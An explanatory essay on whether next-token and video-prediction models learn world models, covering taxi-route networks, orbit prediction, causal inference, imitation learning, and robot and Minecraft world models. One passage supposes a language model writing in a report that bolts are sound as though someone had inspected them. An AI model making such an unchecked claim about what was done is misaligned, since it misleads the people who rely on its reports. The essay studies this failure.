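Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, built a corpus about a world they knew exactly, a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They computed the shortest routes between pairs of intersections and wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They then trained a network from scratch to predict the next token. For pairs of intersections not paired in training, 97% of the routes it produced were the shortest possible. A probe recovered the current intersection along a route with 91% accuracy.

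The researchers then introduced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. A driver with a map would find another way. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid rides fell from 99% to 66%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 6%. The training rides average about 40 tokens, so a 1% chance per turn would put at least one detour into about a third of rides. About a third of the rides failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a ride invalid.

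Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect Four to explain why near-perfect next-token accuracy did not reveal this weakness. Players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows tall. A program that picks a column at random uses no information about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full. Only a test that covers more than one move ahead can expose such a program.

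They therefore compared longer continuations. Two rides that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1 for recognising this, while a network trained on random wandering through the streets scored 0.50. The second network was also better at telling different situations apart, and 93% of its rides were still valid when half of its turns were subject to the worst kind of detour.

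The kind of ride probably mattered more than the quantity. A corpus of efficient routes contains no examples of a driver recovering from a pointless turn. The random rides did make up a far larger corpus, 4.7 billion tokens compared with 120 million. But when Vafa and colleagues trained a network of the same large design on 1.7 billion tokens of nearly shortest routes, it did about as badly as the network trained on 120 million.

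Even so, someone could probably draw most of the map from the efficient routes, because every ride lists its origin, destination and turns. If so, the text contained most of the information, but the network needed little of it to predict the next token on those routes. Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello. A network trained on championship games failed as soon as they forced unusual moves on it, while one trained on synthetic games played almost perfectly.

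They also reconstructed a street map from the rides that the random-walk network generated. The map contained impossible streets and flyovers, and they concluded that the network was very far from recovering the real map.

Beckmann and colleagues re-examined the same network in September 2026 and reached a different conclusion. They could decode 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They then changed the taxi's position inside the network to another intersection, one block from its destination. In 200 trial cases, the network chose the right turn for the new position 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when they inserted a random intersection. The network seems to have a good map and to use it when choosing turns.

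The network mostly had trouble keeping track of where it was on the map. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity. When a taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go, the signal for its true position weakens, and the pattern for another intersection can take over. Such situations made up 0.1% of the states in ordinary rides but 5.4% in the test used to draw the map. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal at every step, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success on detours rose only from 63% to 72%, so losing track of position does not explain all the errors.

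Their result shows that the reconstructed map is an unfair test of whether the network has a map, because the reconstruction also depended on how well the network kept track of its location on unusually long rides. The distinction would matter little to a passenger, who could be misdirected in either case.

The networks trained on efficient routes still did poorly in the reanalysis. Only 13% to 17% of intersections could be decoded to the same standard, and probes recovered at most 24% of the connections between streets, compared with 89% for the random-walk network. The original probe was 91% accurate, but the two groups used different probes and counted different things, so the figures are not directly comparable. Even so, relying on the original probe alone would have greatly overstated what these networks had learned.

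Changing the training objective also helped. Beckmann and colleagues compared two smaller networks trained on random rides. One predicted only the next token, while the other also predicted its own next internal state. Probes recovered 82% of the street connections from the first network and 95% from the second. Both learned from the same kind of data, so the difference must come from how they learned.

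### Orbits without Newton's law

Astronomy offers a famous case of accurate prediction without the underlying law. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and could predict them very well. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law also explains a great deal besides orbits. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained like Kepler, on positions alone, would end up with anything like Newton's law.

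Researchers simulated ten million sequences of planets moving around suns and trained a network to predict the next positions, which it did with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, giving it the true force at only 1% of the points. If the network had organised its predictions around Newton's quantities, it should have needed few examples, but its force predictions were poor. In a larger version of the test, a program searched for the formula that best matched the predicted forces in each of five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, none of them sensible. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a learner that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

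Some of this failure was unavoidable, because the positions contain almost no information about the planet's mass, m₂, even though the force is proportional to it. The simulation leaves out the planets' pull on one another, and a planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun. But the distance r can be calculated directly from the positions, and none of the five formulas made the force inversely proportional to r².

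In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the rest to the network's design. The original study had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The tokens' vectors started out random, so the network had to learn from data which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly. A probe of the vectors scored an R² of 0.86, which Liu and colleagues consider too inaccurate for computing distances. In a simplified version of the task, they gave the network the coordinates as continuous numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Its predictions were then more accurate than those of the networks that used bins.

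It still did not learn Newton's law. When the network could use the previous 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, and the force less well, at about 0.9. Liu and colleagues then let the network see only the last two positions, and the scores reversed, with the force at 0.999. The reason is easiest to see from an approximate form of Newton's equation of motion,

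rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + aΔt²,

where rₜ is now the planet's position at step t, Δt is the time between steps, and a is the acceleration that the force produces. Given only rₜ and rₜ₋₁, a network can predict the next position accurately only by working out something equivalent to a. Liu and colleagues did not intervene on the force they decoded, but this makes it likely that the network used it.

The version that learned ellipses also predicted the orbits more accurately, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. An objective that rewards accurate positions therefore favours Kepler's ellipses over Newton's force law here. Liu and colleagues got a network to represent the force without adding any measurement, but they chose two positions as its input because they already knew the form of Newton's equations, which somebody studying an unknown law would not.

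Vafa and colleagues suggest that next-token training encourages networks to group situations by what can come next. When they trained an Othello network further to report the whole board, the boards it reported were often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the taxi network, where intersections that allow the same turns have similar representations. That network also had a detailed map, and the grouping helped, because a taxi that mistook one intersection for a similar one could still make a legal turn. A network that groups situations this way may therefore also have a more detailed model of the world.

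These are all small networks, each trained from scratch on one kind of sequence. They show the results of next-token prediction on particular data, and their failures may not carry over to a current chatbot whose training data includes physics textbooks and street directories.

### What writers leave to the senses

In a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues looked for gaps in what large language models learn about everyday concepts. They asked models to rate about 4,400 words that people had already rated. The ratings covered how pleasant or emotionally arousing each word was, how strongly people experienced the thing through sight, smell or other senses, and how much it involved actions of the hands, feet or other parts of the body.

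The models agreed most with people on features that have little to do with the body, such as emotional tone, less on sensory features, and least on actions. Models also trained on images were closer to people on the visual features. This fits the idea that people rarely write down some information, such as how their fingers move when they open a jar, and that images supply some of what text leaves out. However, commercial models with and without image training also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the images.

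It's also unclear how much we can learn about world models from the ratings. A person rates how much a jar involves the hands from her own experience, and a model that rates it differently might still correctly predict that a wet hand will slip on the lid. The study is better evidence about whether models have human-like concepts than about whether they can predict what happens.

### Simulating an environment in text

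A more direct test is to have a language model predict the result of an action. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *From Word to World* with five text environments: a household, a science laboratory, an adventure game, an online shop and a set of software tools. The model had to produce the environment's response to an action such as opening a drawer, and in most tests only an exact match counted as correct.

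Without any examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the strongest models tested, predicted 65% of the responses in the household and 57% in the laboratory. Three examples raised these figures to 77% and 73%. GPT-5 went from 9% to 44% in the adventure game. Three examples cannot teach a model much about how objects behave, so wording probably caused a good part of the initial failure. Exact matching makes this problem worse, because there are many ways to describe the same room.

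Li, Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned a much smaller model, with about seven billion parameters, on records of an agent's actions and the environments' responses. It reached 99.9% in the household and 98.6% in the laboratory, but only 71% in the adventure game and 79% in the shop. The training was still next-token prediction, so the main change was in what the text recorded. Even with new layouts and types of room, agents succeeded about as often in the household model's simulation as in the real environment, so the model had not merely memorized the rooms in its training data.

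A simulator can predict single steps correctly and still become inaccurate over a long task. To measure this, Li, Wang and colleagues let agents complete tasks inside the simulation and replayed the same actions in the real environment. They then divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the agents' ordinary success rate in that environment. The average ratio was between 0.91 and 0.96 in the household, laboratory and adventure game. It was only 0.67 in the shop, because the model could not predict which products a search would return. When the researchers supplied this missing information by starting the simulation with real search results from the shop, the ratio for one agent, GPT-4o, rose from 0.56 to almost 1.

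The simulator's reliability also depended on which agents' behaviour the training records covered. The records came from GPT-4o, which usually acted sensibly, and the simulator was less reliable for weaker agents, which do odd things that GPT-4o would not. Li, Wang and colleagues compared training on 4,000 laboratory records from GPT-4o with training on 1,000 from each of four different agents. With the mixed records, the average ratio for four other agents that were not in the mixture rose from 0.83 to 0.91. For one of these, the weak agent GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 0.49 to 0.81, but that ratio depends on few successes because the agent completes only about 13% of the real tasks. The ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.87 to 0.75.

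The taxi networks trained on efficient routes had a similar problem. Records of competent behaviour contain few examples of what happens after a mistake, and more records of the same kind would add few new ones.

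## Why records of behaviour may not show what an action will cause

Records of sensible behaviour leave out most mistakes, and they can also mislead about the actions they do contain. Engineers inspect bridges more often when they suspect problems, so the most inspected bridges tend to have the most cracks. Someone who learned about bridges only from these records might conclude that inspections cause cracks. The records would be accurate and would help this person predict which bridges have cracks, but cancelling inspections would not remove the cracks.

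### Sutton's argument and Patel's replies

Sutton thinks language models learn from the wrong kind of record. In his 2025 interview with Patel, he said their training data shows what a person did in a given situation, whereas experience consists of one's own actions and what happened next.

Sutton begins by claiming that language models only predict what a person would say. People have models of the world, but he does not think that mimicking people amounts to having one. Patel replied that predicting trillions of tokens of internet text would seem to require a world model. The Othello and taxi networks give Patel some support, though they learned from much tidier sequences than internet text.

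Sutton next claimed that events do not surprise a language model. Patel pointed out that you can ask a model what the user will probably say next, and it will answer. Sutton agreed but did not count the answer as a real prediction, because the model does not change when the user says something else. Patel gave two counterexamples. A model working on a maths problem may detect that its approach is failing and start again, and pretraining itself consists of predicting the next token and adjusting to the error. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world does in response.

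They seem to be talking about different stages of a model's lifecycle. Patel is right about pretraining, where errors do change the model's weights. Once the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, though its answers can still depend on earlier text in the conversation. If an engineer tells it that the bridge deck sagged 19 millimetres, not the 12 it predicted, it may revise its other estimates for the rest of the conversation. So grounding as correction can occur within a conversation, but it doesn't carry over to the next one.

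The last part of Sutton's argument is that without a goal, there is no right thing to say, and so no ground truth. He concluded that text cannot even give a model prior knowledge, because a prior is an initial belief about the truth, and in this setup there is no truth. Patel suggested that next-token prediction is the goal. Sutton answered that predicting tokens does not influence them, so it is not a goal in any substantial sense. He accepted that a model trained to find proofs has a goal, but he thinks mathematics is a special case because it consists of working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned.

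The step about prior knowledge is the weakest. Somebody who reads about an estuary's tides before visiting can later check her beliefs against the tides, even though nothing tested them while she was reading. Patel makes a similar point about models in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, where he argues that what matters is whether a model of people helps a system start learning from ground truth. He also argues that imitation learning and reinforcement learning are continuous with each other. He describes pretraining as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long, in which the reward depends on how well the model predicted the token. He grants that the token only shows what a person was likely to write.

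Patel therefore suspects that the choice between "world model" and "model of people" is a dispute about words. He objects that Sutton defines a world model by the process that supposedly produces one and ignores what the system can do. This is a fair criticism of some of what Sutton said. But Sutton also wants an agent to have a "transition model", which predicts the consequences of the agent's actions. Whether a system predicts those consequences correctly is a factual question, and a system can predict its training records perfectly and still get the consequences wrong.

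### Seeing and doing

In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, half are severely ill and half mildly ill. Doctors give a certain treatment mostly to the severely ill patients.

| | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |

The treatment raises the recovery rate from 30% to 50% in severe cases and from 80% to 90% in mild ones. But across all the records, treated patients recover less often than untreated ones, 58% against 70%, because more of them were severe cases to begin with.

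Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, uses different notation for two questions that are easy to confuse. P(y | x) is the probability of y among the cases where x happened. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if somebody makes x happen, whatever would have happened otherwise. Here y is recovery and x is treatment, so P(y | x) is 58%. To find P(y | do(x)), we need the recovery rate if the hospital treated everyone. Writing z for severity, we take the rate in each group and weight it by the group's share of all patients:

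P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%.

The same calculation for treating no one gives 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% = 55%. The treatment therefore raises recovery by 15 percentage points, although the records seem to show a 12-point decrease. Severity is a *confounder*, a factor that influences both the action and the result.

If nobody had written down how ill the patients were, the records would contain only the bottom row of the table. A second hospital could have the same records if its doctors chose whom to treat by tossing a coin and the treatment itself lowered the recovery rate from 70% to 58%.

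The records never show what would have happened to the 500 untreated patients if they had been treated. Treating everyone would have produced 290 recoveries (29%) if none of those 500 would have recovered, and 790 (79%) if all of them would have. The records are consistent with both figures. The proof in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) uses this uncertainty to show that observation alone does not determine the results of a sequence of actions unless everyone in the data took that sequence.

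Collecting more of these records would not help. With a million of them, the hospital would know the 12-point gap to within about a tenth of a point, but the gap would still have the wrong sign as an estimate of the treatment's effect. If the hospital instead ran a small trial, randomly assigning half of 200 patients to treatment, severity would no longer influence who got treated. The treated group would have better results in about 98% of such trials.

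*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes a system by a set of equations, each of which computes one variable from other variables and from chance factors outside the system. It represents an intervention on x by replacing the equation for x with a constant. The paper distinguishes three layers of questions, about what we see, what would happen if we acted, and what would have happened if we had acted differently. It proves that data from a lower layer almost never determine all the answers at a higher one. Exceptions exist, but a system picked at random has zero probability of being one.

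In their own medical example, the records mislead in the opposite direction, making a harmful drug look helpful. Patients with a natural resistance to a disease usually also have high blood pressure, which prompts doctors to prescribe the drug. In the records, 74% of patients who took the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who didn't. But the resistant patients mostly survive with or without the drug, and it harms everyone else. The survival rate would be 25% if all patients took it and 40% if none did.

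The theorem applies when observations are all we have. We may still be able to learn about causes by combining observations with partial knowledge of what influences what, which is the subject of much of the work by Bareinboim and colleagues. The first hospital could calculate the 70% and the 55% from its records if they included severity and the hospital knew that severity was the only confounder. The same records usually can't show that there are no other confounders.

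The problem also arises when an agent makes decisions as it moves from state to state. In this setting, *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs pairs of environments that produce the same observations but respond differently to interventions. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) describes a related limit in electronic health records, where the observed data may not separate a patient's physiology from how a particular site delivers care.

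A language model trained on the hospital's incomplete records would reach its lowest loss by giving "recovered" a probability of 0.58 after "treated". That's the right answer for a treated patient from the archive, but a health official deciding whether to treat everyone needs a different number. A statistician with the same records and no other knowledge would have the same problem, and so would a robot that watched the wards through a camera.

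### Text that records experiments

Real text, however, contains more than the bottom row of the table. Doctors write down how ill their patients are and why they chose a treatment, and medical journals publish trials. A model that reads "in a randomised trial, 70% of treated patients recovered, compared with 55% of the others" has the result of an intervention without carrying one out.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) develop this reply in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They quote Pearl's claim that a system which only optimises some property of observed data stays on the lowest layer of the hierarchy, and answer that passive data need not be observational. Data from an experiment are still interventional when a person or a language model reads them in a scientific paper instead of running the experiment.

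This is a good answer for interventions that somebody has tried and reported, but it doesn't help with a treatment nobody has tested or a cable nobody has removed. For such cases, a system might learn from text how to run its own experiments. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a system could learn this purely by imitation.

In their simplest environment, five variables, A to E, influence one another in a pattern that changes with every episode. An agent first gets five steps to set variables and watch what happens to the others, then has to make one variable as large as possible. The researchers trained a network to imitate an expert that set each variable in turn, worked out the pattern and chose the best action. In all the training episodes, D had no influence on E, even indirectly. In the test episodes, setting D was the main way to influence E. The network still earned nearly the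 best possible reward, and its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of simple rules or strategies based on correlations.

The network had therefore learned to discover a causal link that its training data never contained. In a version with ten variables, it also learned to experiment only on the five a cue marked as relevant, even when those five formed a combination it had never encountered.

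None of this contradicts the theorem, because the network got its information about D and E by intervening during the test. When it could only observe, it did not get enough information. For the hospital, the equivalent would be a model that had read many accounts of trials and could design a good one for the new treatment, though somebody would still have to run it.

In another experiment, closer to the problem of missing severity, networks learned to pick up the object that differed from the rest. In training, that object always differed in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards could not show which feature mattered. Some networks also learned to predict short explanations that mentioned only the shape. In tests where one object had the odd colour, another the odd shape and a third the odd texture, these networks tended to choose the one with the odd shape. Networks that had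 learned from explanations about texture chose by texture.

A doctor's note that she treated a patient because the case was severe could help a model in the same way. But the networks learned whichever feature the explanations mentioned. If the doctor misunderstands her own results, her explanation will lead a model to the wrong conclusion just as effectively, and the records will not correct the error.

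Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word. They put the odd-one-out task into words and gave the model four worked examples in which the relevant feature was one of two, such as colour or shape. The model could then experiment and solve cases where the third feature was relevant, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning. The researchers had also selected examples that worked well for the first two features. They caution that all their causal systems were small and simple, and they expect models that also learn by acting to develop more robust strategies.

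### A model that takes its own words as evidence

A model that has learned from experts can go wrong in another way when it begins to act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model trained on records of the expert learns that the expert opens each box half the time and that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

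Suppose a model learns from records of an expert who knew which of two boxes held a prize and always opened that box. The model must then choose a box without information about where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random and predicts what will be inside. In every record where the expert opened box 1, the prize was there, so the model assigns a probability of 1 to finding it there, but the correct probability is ½. The location of the prize is a confounder because it influenced the expert's choice but not the model's. In Pearl's notation, the model has used P(prize | box 1), which is 1, instead of P(prize | do(box 1)), which is ½.

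Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion, and it can persist despite repeated failure. In a second example, a player chooses among five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If a model imitating this expert picks machine 3 and treats the choice as though the expert had made it, the odds that machine 3 is the best one, compared with any other machine, rise by a factor of 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. If the machine then fails to pay, the odds fall by a factor of 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. The odds therefore double each time the model plays machine 3 and loses.

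In one simulated run, the model chose machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, although machine 1 was the best. When Ortega and colleagues had the model learn only from the payouts, without treating its own choices as evidence, it had mostly settled on machine 1 by the end of each of the three runs they report.

A language model can make this mistake because it predicts each new word from text that includes its own earlier words. Inspectors who write "the bolts on the north tower are sound" have usually looked at the bolts. A model asked to draft a report might write that sentence because such reports often contain sentences like it, and then continue as though someone had looked. The mistake is small when the prompt contains what an inspector would have known, such as the condition of the bolts.

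To prevent it, Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act during training while an expert shows what she would have done at each step, so that the model learns from situations its own choices produced. The expert must be available during training. Ortega and colleagues argue that recorded demonstrations are not enough in general, because when the model departs from the recording, nobody knows what the expert would have done next. More recordings don't solve this if they leave out the information the expert acted on.

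The 2021 analysis describes models that only imitate. Developers now also train language models on the results of the models' own outputs, which should reduce the problem wherever those results reveal the mistake.

### What an agent must know to reach many goals

Patel wants to judge a world model by what a system can do. A proof in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) partly supports him. It shows that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals, however it was trained, must have learned how its environment responds to actions.

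Their proof extracts this knowledge by offering the agent choices. Imagine a robot whose push opens a certain gate with probability 0.7. We give it the goal of pushing 100 times and having the gate open either at most k times or more than k times, and its first move must commit it to one of these outcomes. If k is 40, a competent robot will bet on more than 40 openings, and if k is 90, it will bet on at most 90. As we raise k, its choice switches at about 70, so we can infer that the probability is about 0.7 without the robot having to report it.

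In general, let P be the true probability that an action taken in one state leads to another state, and let P̂ be the estimate we extract from the agent's choices. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

Here n is the largest number of successive sub-goals the agent can handle, and δ is its maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent. With P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the truth. The bound shrinks as the agent manages longer goals or fails less often. Rare events are harder to estimate because a small absolute error may still be many times larger than P.

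The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the probabilities never change and that the agent sees the whole state. Real environments often violate these conditions. For instance, no action can reverse a patient's death. The theorem also assumes that the agent doesn't choose at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that do and to environments that the agent sees only in part. The paper also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough.

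Agents with very short horizons are an exception. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that always makes the best choice for the next step, whatever the probabilities are, so nobody can infer the probabilities from its choices. A system could therefore do very well at immediate tasks without a model of those probabilities.

Even an agent that satisfies the theorem may not know every causal relation in its environment. If two quantities change in the same time step, it can pursue its goals without knowing which influences the other. Richens and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Richens and Everitt, which showed that an agent must learn such relations to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in the environment.

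The theorem does not settle the dispute between Sutton and Patel, because it doesn't show that any language model is this competent, but it does make the dispute less about words. If a model trained on text could reliably achieve varied goals that take many steps, its behaviour would contain a transition model of the kind Sutton wants, even if he objected to how it was trained. If its training records didn't determine the effects of important actions, it could achieve such goals only by luck or by learning more as it acted. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the result as a reason to train language models directly to predict how an environment will respond.

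### How well current models experiment

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether current models can find out by experiment what causes what. It simulates production systems, such as greenhouses, bioreactors and hospital wards, in which something has gone wrong. The model can read roughly 26 signals and adjust roughly 25 controls. It has 15 experiments, each on 400 units, to find the cause and recommend a repair. The researchers assign the controls' causal roles at random, so textbook knowledge is an unreliable guide.

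An answer counts as a success only if the repair achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement and the model gives a mostly correct account of the causes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43% of the simulated systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models succeeded in less than 4%.

Some of the systems resemble the hospital whose records make a helpful treatment look harmful. To repair them, the model has to move a control in the opposite direction from the one the correlation suggests. Astra's success rate on these systems was 56%, Sol's was 39% and Opus's was 38%, counting only whether the repair worked. The figures for Astra and Sol are rough because they come from three attempts at each of six systems. All three models almost always failed when a system had two independent causes, or when a treatment helped one group of patients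 and harmed another.

Chen and colleagues also traced where each investigation failed. Most open-weight models tested a control that affected the cause, on its own, in fewer than half of the systems. The strongest models usually tested the right controls but often missed the dose or combination that worked. Models nearly always recommended a successful repair once they had tried it, so they had more trouble choosing experiments than recognising success.

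A second set of tasks consisted of specific causal questions, so the model did not have to decide what to investigate. With an agent design that separates planning from analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 98% of the simpler questions correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96%. Astra and Sol, which were the best at repairs, answered only 62% and 66% correctly, so doing well on one kind of task did not guarantee doing well on the other. All these models can draw on accounts of experiments in their training text, as Lampinen and colleagues suggested. But commercial models also receive much training after pretraining, and the test cannot separate the effects of the two.

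## Whether unlabelled video supplies what text lacks

Video of a bridge records how far the deck sways, even if the engineers' reports are all wrong because they relied on the same incorrect wind speed. Nobody has to label the footage as right or wrong. People often conflate the claim that a system needs labels with the claim that it needs contact with the world. A good world model learned from unlabelled video would be evidence against the first claim but not the second, because the video is itself a form of contact with the world.

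Video also changes the argument between Sutton and Patel. Sutton objected that the next token is what a model should say, not what the world does. But when a model predicts the next frame of unedited footage, the correct answer is what the world did, so training checks its predictions against events. Training still doesn't check them against the results of the model's own actions, because the model hasn't taken any. A lot of online video, such as cartoons and edited films, is also a less direct record of events than bridge footage.

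### LeCun and Hassabis on sensory data

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks machines should learn how the world works, and even how to act in it, largely by observation. He thinks a system can get most of its knowledge by predicting missing parts of sensory data such as video, and needs only a little experience of acting. He agrees with Sutton that text is not enough, but expects much more from passive data than Sutton does.

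Hassabis counts correlating video and sound with text as a proper form of grounding, and he told Patel that he expected it to improve models' understanding of physics. For active grounding, he had in mind a realistic simulation or game. An agent in such a simulation influences what it learns next. For example, it can remove a cable from a simulated bridge and see what happens, while a model trained on footage depends on someone having filmed such an event.

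A model trained on several kinds of data may not use them all. Xie and Alanwar tested robot policies, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In a scene where only the instruction identified the task, one policy completed the task in 97% of trials. In scenes where the layout identified the task, the same kind of policy ignored the instruction and never completed the instructed task. Conversely, when the researchers gave every training frame a visual tag that identified the task, the policy did not learn to use the tag, because the instruction was already enough. A model trained on both bridge reports and bridge footage might learn little from the footage wherever the reports were enough to predict the next token.

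### Predicting a summary instead of pixels

Most video generators learn to turn noisy video back into clean video, then produce new video by starting from noise. They have to fill in the whole picture, including details nobody could predict. Suppose we divide each frame of the bridge footage into 1,000 patches, with unpredictable ripples on the water filling 990 of them and the deck filling the other 10. If each wrongly predicted patch adds 1 to the error, learning to predict the deck perfectly only reduces the total error from 1,000 to 990, so the model gets little reward in training for learning the part an engineer cares about.

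LeCun's alternative is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of the missing video. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, a paper LeCun co-wrote, trained one by hiding patches of video clips and minimising

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁.

Here y is the full clip and x is the same clip with patches removed. The encoder E turns the visible patches into vectors, and the predictor P uses these to predict the vectors for the missing patches, with Δ giving their positions. The target vectors come from Ē, a second encoder whose input includes the missing patches. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and target vectors.

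The encoder can leave the unpredictable ripples out of its vectors, so the predictor does not have to predict them. But it could also reduce the loss to zero by producing the same vector for every clip. To prevent this, Assran and colleagues set Ē's weights to a slowly updated average of E's past weights instead of training Ē directly, so the two encoders cannot simply adjust to each other at each step. *World Models*, a survey from 2026, describes the approach as a shift from "generative" to "predictive" learning.

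The encoder may also leave out something important, such as a hairline crack, which takes up very little of the picture and may not help predict the rest of the clip. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that a model that predicts summaries is limited by the information those summaries contain.

### Sixty-two hours with a robot arm

V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video and a million still images. No one labelled the clips for this training, but the researchers influenced which ones were included by filtering one large source to resemble several existing datasets of human activities. A smaller model trained on the filtered version scored 1.4 points higher on average in tests of visual understanding than one trained on the unfiltered version.

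At this stage the model could predict missing parts of a video but could not take an action as input. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, or about one hour for every 16,000 hours of passive video. They call this video unlabelled because it has no rewards and no record of which attempts succeeded. But it includes the position of the arm and gripper in every frame, and the researchers calculated each action from the change in position between frames. People controlled the arm remotely, so the recordings show the results of interventions.

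To use the model, the researchers give it a picture of the goal. It predicts the results of many possible movements and chooses the movement whose predicted summary is closest to the summary of the goal picture. The arm makes that movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the process repeats.

The team tested the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded robot movements. Each figure below comes from 20 trials.

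| Task | V-JEPA 2 with robot data | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Octo had trained on over a million robot recordings, and V-JEPA 2's action predictor on about 23,000, so the difference was not due to more robot data. This is good evidence that passive video can greatly reduce the need for recorded actions. It is weaker evidence that predicting summaries works better than predicting pixels. The researchers also adapted Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video, to the same robot data. Cosmos never picked up and placed an object, but it considered only a tenth as many candidate actions per round as V-JEPA 2. Even so, it took four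 minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds.

For the pick-and-place tasks, the robot also needed people to supply pictures of two intermediate steps as well as the final goal. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well, because the model had to infer from the picture which way the arm would move. Its predictions also became less accurate the further ahead they went.

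### Learning what the keys do in Minecraft

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) measured more directly how much action data a world model needs. Its system, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of video of people playing Minecraft. The researchers gave it all the video but varied how many hours came with a record of the players' keyboard and mouse actions. They then compared its predictions for the next 16 frames with the actual frames, using two measures of image similarity. Both measures are scaled so that 0% is the result with no recorded actions and 100% is the result with all of them.

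With 10 hours of actions, the model scored 53% on one measure and 75% on the other. With 100 hours, about 4% of the total, it scored 85% and 100%. Without actions, a model can still learn that players sometimes turn left and sometimes break a block, and what each looks like. It learns from the recorded actions which key goes with which result.

This knowledge also carried over to new places. In another experiment, the model received actions only for the Overworld, the game's ordinary landscape of forests and oceans. It had unlabelled video of the other two dimensions, which have different blocks and scenery, and it scored 76% and 80% there. The unlabelled video mattered, because a model trained only on the Overworld made poor predictions in one of the other dimensions.

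Sixteen frames is less than a second of play, and image similarity can miss a small but important mistake, so the researchers also had a person play inside the simulation. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks in a version of Dreamer 4 trained with all the actions, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model they tested. After the player placed a few blocks, the earlier model often filled in a large structure the player had not built. This resembles the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe. In recordings, a few blocks in a row are good evidence that somebody is building a wall, but the wall doesn't appear until the player places the rest.

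To avoid related mistakes, Hafner and colleagues prevented the world model from using information about the agent's current task, so that its predictions would depend on actions and not on what a player with that task usually achieves. They also did not train its predictions on the clips selected because the player succeeded, since doing so would have made the simulation too optimistic.

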